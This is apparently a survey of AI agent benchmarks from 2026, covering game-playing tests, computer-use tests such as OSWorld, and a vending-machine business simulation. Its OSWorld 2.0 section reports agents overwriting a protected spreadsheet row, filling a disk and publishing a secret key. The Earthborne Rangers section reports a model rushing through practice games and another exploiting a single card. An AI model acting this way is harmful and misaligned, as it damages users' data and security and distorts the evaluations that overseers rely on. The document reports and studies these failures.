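| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Oddly, Astra also did better with no effort than with low effort under the Standard harness. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves.

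The Next Web also criticizes the comparison most widely shared at the time, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it mixes the two harnesses. But Astra did much better with either harness. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easy public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. OpenAI was right that the original harness had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, but the harness was not the main reason for the model's low score.

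Results with other harnesses suggest that Opus 5 also had unused ability. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that let Opus 5 search a log of past boards and write and run its own scripts. However, ARC Prize does not count scores on the public games as evidence of general ability, and the human testers did not have a code interpreter.

The adapter seems the better choice for comparisons with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness tests whether a worker can leave notes good enough to resume from when everything else is gone, which also matters in research. Astra was much weaker at this. ARC Prize's list of results does not name the harness behind each score, so we cannot tell from the November figures near 100% whether this weakness remained.

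### How Astra played

Astra's notes were more precise and compact than those of other models ARC Prize had looked at. It made up a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colors. In another game, it used one short line to record the turn, its coordinates, what it was carrying (nothing) and the direction it faced. These notes describe the games as sets of objects and rules, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do in the spring.

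Astra went further when ARC Prize also tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened on the board.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it won. It found instead that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra beat typical successful players, and counting people who didn't finish would make the comparison even more favorable to it.

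Action efficiency doesn't account for money or energy, and Astra was still much more expensive than a person. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The human testers cost about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. If people finished the private games as often as the public ones, each completed game would cost about $35, a tenth of Astra's cost. They probably finish fewer, which would narrow the difference. ARC Prize adds that most of the human fee pays for people's time, and that the energy a brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

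### Smaller models and the open competition

Smaller and openly available models did not quickly match frontier models on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The same two scores were 78.1% and 5.81% for an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 61.3% and 2.82% for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, and 57.5% and 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Size did not fully predict scores on ARC-AGI-3, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35% and xAI's Grok 4.7 only 10.05%.

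Nearly all of these models would have been impressive on the grid puzzles a year earlier. They could infer a rule from examples, but evidently this did not enable them to discover one by acting. The low scores may also reflect the harness, or a lack of practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could generate many look-alike games for training, as they probably did with the grid puzzles. The unfamiliar mechanics in the private set make such training less useful but don't rule it out.

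ARC Prize 2026 has an ARC-AGI-3 track whose final ranking is based on the fully private games. A 30-day preview in 2025 used three public and three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% by trial and error, guided by a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. Frontier models scored much lower on the full test in March, although the preview games were fewer and different.

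ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that the three leading entries at the 2026 track's first milestone, at the end of June, all used open language models. Tufa Labs won again with The Duck, in which the 27-billion-weight model Qwen 3.6 writes and runs Python code to examine the board and choose its moves. The team found that its hand-built tools made the model worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the board as an image. The second entry, Reki, shows pictures of recent boards to Google's Gemma-4-31B, updates a written memory about every ten steps, and stops clicking on kinds of objects that never respond. The third, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, works similarly, and its best run had all of its several optional extras turned off. Murad also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly, as one would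 expect if the hidden games are different.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize considers that Astra has met its challenge of building a working model of an unfamiliar world and reaching a goal without specific instructions. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position in September.

The result matters for automated science because part of a scientist's work is finding hidden rules by experiment. In March it was reasonable to think models could not do this in an unfamiliar setting, and by September it no longer was. But experiments in these games are unusually convenient. The outcome appears at once, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so the player never has to repeat a trial to check whether a result was a fluke.

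*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* identifies further limits, including that many of the mechanics can be understood from changes visible right next to the thing the player moved. Its proposals for harder tests include rules that contradict familiar experience, longer plans whose subgoals depend on each other, and worlds too large to model pixel by pixel, so that an agent has to decide which details matter. ARC Prize is considering a different direction for its next benchmark and is looking for ways to test whether AI can improve itself and innovate in open-ended ways.

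## Long video games and board games

The ARC-AGI-3 games are unfamiliar but short, and most attempts take people a few minutes. Commercial games can take tens of hours, so an agent has to keep track of its plans and discoveries long after its early moves have left the context window. Many of these games are also famous, and models' training data includes guides to them. A long familiar game therefore mainly tests whether an agent can keep making progress over thousands of steps toward a goal it already understands, while a novel game tests whether it can work out what to do at all.

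### Pokémon

In Pokémon Red and Blue (1996), the player walks across a region, trains captured creatures, wins eight badges and then fights a final series of battles. The route includes caves and buildings full of mazes and puzzles. A person needs about 25 hours to finish FireRed, a remake of Red, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (qingze, 2026).

David Hershey of Anthropic set up a public stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym, even though its harness gave it text from the game's memory and a navigation tool. *On getting unstuck* describes some of its worst moments. In Mt. Moon, an early cave, Claude once decided the way out was to let all its Pokémon faint, again and again. Another time it kept using a move called Dig, which returned it to the entrance. It also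 spent three days wandering around one city.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, after about 813 hours by Google's count. It had a stronger harness than Claude's, with a small map, data on which squares were walkable, and helper agents prompted in advance to find paths and solve boulder puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Red that August in about 6,500 steps, also with map information from the game's memory. These harnesses did much of the seeing and navigating, the things Claude was worst at. The step counts are hard to compare because one harness may allow a single button press per step and another a whole sequence.

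Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, shows how unevenly an agent can progress. The figures come from *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026):

| Part of Pokémon Red | Steps taken by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Everything before Silph Co. | 29,000 |
| Silph Co., a large office building | just over 50,000 |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 |

To get through Silph Co., the player has to pick up a key card from the floor. Opus 4.5 often missed items on the ground and treated them as worthless. When it did notice the card, it often mistook the card for an unimportant character, and it kept searching the same floors for weeks. In the mansion, switches open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 could not work out how they did this, and it wrote its wrong conclusions into its notes.

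False notes do lasting damage because the agent rereads its notes at every step, while the harness discards old screens that could contradict them. In one of qingze's early experiments, a small model wrote that all movement directions failed. It then acted on this note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. Similarly, an agent can get stuck in a loop if it loses its record of a failed attempt, because it then has little reason not to repeat it.

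Later models kept better notes. qingze cites Anthropic's comparison of two models after 14,000 steps of playing Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and had ten files sorted into directories, including a file of lessons from its own failures.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps, but then got stuck there for months. The player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes the delay to the model's poor vision. A viewer disagreed in a comment on the post, saying that the model could see that the switch tile looked different but dismissed it as decoration. According to the viewer, the model once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then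 deleted the note while tidying its files. If the viewer is right, better vision alone would not have solved the problem.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches, and it gave up sooner on approaches that weren't working. Hershey had also changed the harness, adding tools to zoom in and save screenshots and allowing longer sequences of button presses. But the harness no longer included the extra hints about the visuals or the second copy of Claude that had criticized the first in earlier versions. Viewers also pointed out that this Claude was lucky that none of its Pokémon had learned Dig. Nobody seems to have run the older models in the new harness, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The post describes the win as the result of many small improvements, not a leap in intelligence.

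By then, Gemini had finished Blue without the map, the walkability data or the prepared helpers, although it could still write programs to find its way. Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, reporting in a caption that the model completed FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. The company did not publish the number of steps, the number of attempts or the cost.

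qingze tried to reproduce the result with a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press the eight buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the conversation. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and was still making progress when the run ended at 2,000. That is only one run through the opening of the game, but earlier models had managed far less under similar conditions. On VideoGameBench, a test that also uses raw screenshots, the best frontier models had completed at most 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal.

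qingze estimates that finishing the whole game this way would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars, based on the ratio between the 25 hours a person needs and the 19 minutes that passed on the game's own clock. Scaling up by that ratio gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800, so the estimate looks optimistic.

The model's reasoning also shows that it knew the game from walkthroughs in its training data, even though the maps had been removed from the harness. qingze had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, yet at turn 78 it wrote that its rival was about to choose Charmander and start a battle. It also noted which city to visit and what to collect there, 141 turns before the game gave it the item.

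This knowledge helped most with the overall route. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* notes that the first Gemini run got well past an early Claude simply because Gemini remembered that the way out of one city was behind a tree it could cut down. Models seem to have learned much less about how to solve individual puzzles. Opus 4.5 spent weeks in Silph Co., although its training data surely included descriptions of the place. Pokémon therefore tests endurance and, to a large extent, eyesight, but it is weak evidence about how models handle novelty. Endurance still matters for research, where an agent may have a project's general plan and lose track of what it has tried.

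### NetHack and Slay the Spire

NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters, generates new levels for every playthrough, so memorized routes don't help. Death is permanent, and one careless move can destroy hours of progress. The player must find food, identify unknown objects and judge which monsters to avoid without knowing what is on the next floor.

BALROG, a 2024 benchmark by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, used NetHack as the hardest of its six game environments. Its NetHack score uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player who got as far as the agent is to win, not how much of the dungeon the agent explored. The best model in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored under 2%. Models often failed to use what they knew. They could explain when asked that rotten food is dangerous, but they ate it during play. Detailed guides to NetHack have been online for decades,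 so the game tests an agent's ability to apply general advice to new situations over a long time more than its ability to discover the rules.

We can't learn much about the models of late 2026 from scores this old. Better recent evidence comes from Slay the Spire, a computer card game that shares NetHack's two main difficulties. The player adds cards to a deck while climbing a randomly generated tower, and a single death ends the run.

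The research group Epoch AI uses the game in a benchmark called SpireClimb, in which the model has to click on the screen to play. Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, report that frontier models went from barely beating the game to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting within months. The hardest setting is another matter, as these win rates from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, show:

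| | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, base difficulty | 98% | not given |
| Original game, hardest difficulty | 17% | 85% |
| Sequel, hardest difficulty | 35% | 95% |

GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs at the original game's hardest difficulty, slightly better than Astra, and the other models won almost none of theirs. As of October 2026, the models clearly had not mastered Slay the Spire, though this compares them with top players rather than ordinary ones.

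The original came out nearly a decade ago, so models know a lot about it. Epoch AI added the sequel as a check because it launched only in 2026. Astra won more often at the sequel, but its hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate does not show that prior knowledge is unimportant. Still, if the models had relied entirely on old guides, they should have done badly at the new game. They did reasonably well, although a sequel is not an entirely unknown game.

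A specialized program can play Slay the Spire very well after an enormous amount of practice, as OpenAI Five did with Dota 2. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes an engine that won 90 of 100 games with one character on a very hard setting. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million practice games in a month on a desktop computer. The method needs a fast simulator and a clear way to tell whether the program has won. Some research problems have both, but most laboratories and shops do not.

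### Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI chose the board game Earthborne Rangers because models were unlikely to have memorized it. The player explores a wilderness, completes missions and deals with hostile creatures and obstacles. The game consists almost entirely of cards, so a model can play it as text, and weak vision is not much of a handicap. The benchmark uses the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play them.

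Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives an agent ten playthroughs. The first eight are for practice, and the agent's score is the better of the last two. The agent has to discover the 21 objectives itself. It receives the rulebook and can look up cards, but it must write its own notes to retain specific lessons when the harness compacts its history. The benchmark therefore tests endurance and the ability to handle novelty, though the novelty is in the strategy, since the agent has the rules from the start.

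In the first results, reported in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Ou and Burnham, 2026), scores stayed roughly flat even over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had achieved. The main tactical weakness was handling fatigue. When a creature or obstacle causes fatigue, the player loses cards from the deck, which serves as health, time and resources, and the day ends when the deck runs out.

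| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These numbers fit a simple calculation. If a player uses up one card per round plus those lost to fatigue, a 24-card deck lasts 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round) rounds, or 7.7 rounds when fatigue is 2.1. The models had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives because they pursued their goals without first dealing with the threats around them.

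The models also made poor use of practice games. Players build their own decks, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted. When Ou and Burnham supplied a strategy guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good strategy and carrying one out.

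Epoch AI then recruited 15 people from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and 13 stayed in the study. They used a similar text interface and earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours of play, with a bonus for scoring at least 10 and a larger one for at least 15. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Some participants had prior experience with the game, so the group's median does not show how a typical beginner would perform.

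In September, GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let it avoid much of the planning around fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the same card without realizing its potential, and the best human player had exploited it too. Epoch AI banned the card, arguing that the benchmark should measure broad learning rather than the discovery of a single trick. The ban makes the score more informative about tactics, but finding the trick was a strategic discovery of the kind one would want an automated researcher to make. Epoch AI says that frontier models since Astra have averaged above the human median and have occasionally matched the best players.

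Epoch AI tests whether models learn from practice by comparing runs of two playthroughs, both scored, with runs of ten, because a model with a high score might have played just as well at the start. In July, models scored the same or worse with ten playthroughs. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

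The comparison with human learning is less exact than that title suggests. Epoch AI could not give people a fresh start with only two playthroughs, so its internal analysis compared their final two games with their first two. The first games did not count toward people's scores, and some people may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch AI's reviewers saw no sign of reduced effort in the records of play.

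The harness affects scores here too. In August, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, equivalent to nearly three more objectives, when the harness compacted its history at 250,000 tokens instead of when its context window was almost full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark, argued that the set-up understated what models could learn. It found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes, and suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

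Ou and Burnham had suggested in July that focused training could probably improve results on such games, and that AI companies had not made it a priority. Such training may explain part of the later rise in scores. It explains the gains from practice less well, since knowledge acquired beforehand should help in the first playthrough as well as the tenth, unless the companies specifically trained their models to learn from repeated attempts. That ability would itself be useful in research, because an agent that keeps accurate notes on its failed experiments and changes its approach in response can improve at a project without new training. Ten playthroughs of a five-day segment are still a small test of this ability, and Epoch AI has not yet tried the full campaign, where an early mistake could affect play for twenty days.

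## Operating a computer through its screen

Claude needed only eight buttons to play Pokémon, but an agent that operates a computer can click anywhere on the screen and type anything. The first tests of these agents consisted mostly of chores that took people about two minutes. In 2024 people were far better at these chores than the models. The best agents passed the human score in the winter of 2025–26, and researchers moved on to jobs that take a person an hour or more. Agents now complete much of the work in these jobs, but in results up to November 2026 even the best agents finished fewer than half of the jobs.

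### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent works in the same loop as a game-playing agent, except that it receives a screenshot and replies with a click at certain coordinates, a key combination or some text to type. After each action, the harness waits for the screen to update, then takes another screenshot. Some harnesses also let the model run code, or take several actions before it sees the screen again.

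The best-known test is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. Each task gives the agent an instruction and a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, running the Ubuntu version of Linux. In one task that Epoch AI describes, a presentation is open in LibreOffice Impress and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A successful run might go like this:

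1. The screenshot shows a column of small slide images, and the agent scrolls to the bottom of it.
2. The agent clicks the second-to-last slide.
3. It holds Shift and clicks the last slide, and the next screenshot shows both slides highlighted.
4. It opens the Slide menu and clicks "Duplicate Slide".
5. It sees two new slides, saves the file and reports that it has finished.

A script then checks the final state of the machine, for example by comparing the saved presentation with a correct copy. It does not check how the agent reached that state, so an agent that wrote a program to copy the slides would also pass. An agent that copied the right slides but did not save them would fail a check of the saved file. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, usually because the program lacks a required feature, and the agent passes these by reporting that they are impossible.

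### Passing the human score

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced 369 tasks involving web browsers, spreadsheets, image editors and other ordinary programs. People completed 72.36% of them and the best model 12.24%, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website. The people were college students, and some probably had to learn unfamiliar programs as they went. The models had trouble finding the right place to click and often lacked knowledge of how the programs worked.

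In July 2025 XLANG Lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. The lab fixed more than 300 problems, including changed websites, ambiguous instructions and unreliable checks, and set up a public platform for verifying results. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official results up to August 7, 2026. The table combines some of these results with OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4, as Future Humanism (2026) reported.

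| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | screen only |
| December 11, 2025 | Simular's Agent S3 | 72.6% | best of ten attempts, could run code |
| February 25, 2026 | Lenovo's HIPPO Agent | 74.5% | one attempt, could run code |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OpenAI's own result |
| July 25, 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | one attempt, could run code |
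| August 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | one attempt, screen only |

Agent S3 was the first system in the official results to pass the human score of 72.36%, but only by choosing among ten attempts at each task. Its single attempts averaged 66.0%. HIPPO Agent had the first official result above the human score with one attempt per task, in February 2026.

The human score is also out of date, because the students worked on the original tasks, before XLANG Lab repaired them. Faults in those tasks probably caused some of the students' failures. People would likely do better on the corrected version, so it is uncertain exactly when models overtook them. By August the models' lead was large enough that this uncertainty matters less.

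### What the short tasks test

Epoch AI went through every task in the corrected version by hand. Most take fewer than ten clicks or keyboard entries if done efficiently, and the median is six. Only 5% take more than 50. One of these long tasks is to mark multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

Many of the tasks require little use of the screen. About 15% need only a terminal, the window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands or a short Python script. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of code. Some models downloaded Python packages for editing spreadsheets even when their harness had no tool for running code. Better scores may therefore come partly from programming, which the models were already good at.

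About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. A request for rental cars in Boston gives only the dates, but the checking script also requires the time to be noon. Another task is to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet with enormous cells, and its script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Other instructions are ambiguous. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" meant moving the box or the text inside it. Because of these faults, scores near 90% leave little room for improvement.

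A further 10% of tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes. XLANG Lab has also kept editing the instructions, and Epoch AI found that it had changed another 10% of them since the July 2025 release. Even if every edit had turned a failure into a success, the edits would account for only about ten of the 42 percentage points that Claude's best score gained in a year.

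Training on examples is a likely source of the leading models' success. When XLANG Lab released the corrected version, it attributed that success mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. As with the grid puzzles, developers could supply much of the missing skill by giving models more examples.

### How small errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, an agent finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them.

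| Steps | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 99% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 318 | 4% | 73% |

OSWorld tasks take agents about 30 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks. To finish 90% of tasks that long, an agent could make only one unrecoverable error in about 3,000 steps.

Real agents can do better than this because many errors are easy to undo. If an agent opens the wrong menu, the next screenshot shows the mistake, and the agent can close the menu in a step or two. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten effectively succeeds at 99.9% of steps, and would finish 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Learning to notice mistakes can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many. The most damaging errors are those the agent can't undo, such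 as sending the wrong email, and those it doesn't notice, such as misreading a rule and following the wrong version for the rest of the task.

### Jobs that take an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding the receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should include. If the evidence is incomplete, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another AI model with limited information about the case.

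The tasks use 31 websites that the researchers built and run themselves, including an email service, a bank and a travel site. Real sites change their layouts and block automated visitors, which would make the results hard to repeat. However, the test can't show whether an agent would cope with a redesigned website.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets, while full completion requires all of them. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with a partial score of 54.8%, but it fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

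Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take longer than 163 minutes. Raising the limit from 150 to 500 steps lifted Opus 4.7's partial score from 20.3% to 49.1%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. GPT-5.5, which takes several actions per step, scored 46.7% at 150 steps and stopped improving at 300.

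Scores rose quickly over the summer, but test conditions varied too much for a precise ranking. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 twice on its *Computer Use* page with the same reasoning effort and tool setting, at 44.33% and 31.43% full completion. Steel.dev, which collects published results, warns that the June and August releases of the test differ in their tasks and grading, which may explain such gaps. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on a subset that needs no internet connection. In late November, Steel.dev's list had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models may now do better.

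A partial score can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. In its better entry on Snorkel AI's page, Opus 5 finished 44.33% of the tasks but had a partial score of 77.67%, which implies that it met about 60% of the checkpoints on the tasks it didn't finish. For an expense claim, that could mean a form with the right receipts but the wrong account codes, which someone would have to find and correct.

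Other new tests mix screen use with programming. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it. Only 34% of the public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, so the score reflects professional work in general more than screen use.

### Reliability, speed and cost

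An average score doesn't show whether an agent can repeat a success. An agent that scores 66% might always pass the same two thirds of the tasks, or it might pass each task two times out of three. Only the first agent could be trusted with tasks it has already passed.

In the official OSWorld-Verified results, ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An agent with a 62.6% chance of passing each of the 361 tasks that most evaluations use would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The smaller spread suggests that Agent S3 consistently passed many tasks and consistently failed many others. But choosing among ten attempts raised the score to 69.9%, so the results on some tasks varied between attempts. Most other systems in the official results had only one run.

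Agents are probably faster than people by now, though speed is less useful when they don't finish the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in a simulation of response times, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median for skilled people on the full set is about 96 minutes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra can fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026).

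Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in June. Because it finished only about a fifth of the tasks, each completed task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per attempt and $196 per completed task. Steel.dev lists a later agent, Simular's Sai, at $15.70 per attempt and 28.25% full completion, or about $56 per completed task. A person earning $30 an hour would cost $48 for 1.6 hours of work. The cheapest agents come close to that, but the comparison favors them because it leaves out the work of checking which attempts succeeded, and because the tasks that agents finish tend to be the shorter ones.

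Two of the project's annotators completed every OSWorld 2.0 task, which shows that the tasks are possible. It is less clear how often an ordinary office worker would meet every checkpoint on the first attempt.

### Seeing, planning and checking

Agents can fail because they misread the screen, lose track of the job, or don't check the result. These failures need different remedies.

Models have become much better at finding things on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating buttons and icons in professional software, Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. But agents that work from screenshots can miss targets that move. In a hotel-booking task in OSWorld 2.0, a pop-up that people close easily keeps moving around the screen. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Partly for this reason, only 11% of the tasks that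 take people less than half an hour were also easy for the agents.

Agents also have trouble judging precise shapes by sight. In a design task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry.

Agents lost track of the job more often than they misused the mouse. In one task, the agent adds approved purchases to a spreadsheet while messages in a team chat keep changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible program and preserved the row, but missed one person's approval. In a student visa application, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

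The agents also did little to check and repair their work, spending less than 7% of their activity on recovering from errors and fixing them. Sometimes they noticed a problem and carried on. One agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Another published a software project along with a secret access key.

For research, the visual failures may be the easiest to avoid, since many scientific programs also accept commands or scripts. Poor checking is a bigger problem, because an agent that drops a condition from an experiment can still produce a plausible graph, and there may be no list of checkpoints to show the error.

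These observations come from spring 2026 models. OpenAI says that Astra is better at keeping track of earlier requirements when the user adds new ones, and at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. The rate of full completion also rose from 20.6% with Opus 4.8 to at least 31% with Opus 5, which suggests that models are improving at whole jobs and not only at clicking.

Developers are now training models to overcome these weaknesses. In *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), OpenAI describes a partnership with a company that makes contracting software. They are turning contract work into training tasks, which OpenAI hopes will teach its models to learn a company's rules, carry out long procedures and verify that the result meets the original requirements. If models that learn to check contract work also get better at checking other work, this would help close the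 generality gap. If they don't, developers will have to repeat the process for each profession, which is harder for open-ended research than for contracts, where the requirements are written down.

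## Running a simulated business

The owner of a small business mostly has to decide what needs doing, without the written requirements that come with contract work, and may not learn for weeks whether a decision was right. Simulations compress months of trading into hours, so researchers can test agents on this work repeatedly. In an early test from 2025, models sometimes made a good profit and sometimes failed because a delivery came a few hours later than they expected. By November 2026, the best models ended a simulated year with more than thirty times their starting money. In a test with a more complicated company, most models lost money, though the test did not include the newest models.

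### How the vending machine works

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave an agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots. The machine costs $2 a day to operate, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay for ten days in a row. To restock, the agent has to go through several steps:

1. It searches the web for popular products and for wholesalers near its address.
2. It emails a wholesaler to ask what it sells. If the address belongs to a real company, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about that company from the web.
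3. It sends an order with the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number.
4. A few days later the goods reach its storage room, and it receives an email about them.
5. It tells a second AI agent, which stands in for a worker at the machine, to stock the goods and set the prices.

Each action moves the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and every morning the agent receives a list of what sold.

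GPT-4o also invents the demand for each product by picking a reference price, a base level of sales, and an elasticity, which determines how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a can has a reference price of $2, base sales of ten a day, and an elasticity of 1.5. A price of $2.40 is 20% above the reference, so sales drop by 30%, to seven cans a day. The simulation then adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather, and the variety on offer, and adds random noise.

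If the can costs $1 wholesale, the agent earns $10 a day at the lower price and $9.80 at the higher one, so this pricing error hardly matters. Bargaining the supplier down to 75 cents would raise the daily profit to $12.50.

The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save and look up notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

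### Profits and breakdowns

Each model had five runs. These are some of the results:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The human baseline was one person who had not seen the task before. They played for five hours and completed 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs averaged about 124. Sonnet still gained more per day, roughly $14 against the person's $5. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. That is plausible, but a single run can't show how much people's results vary.

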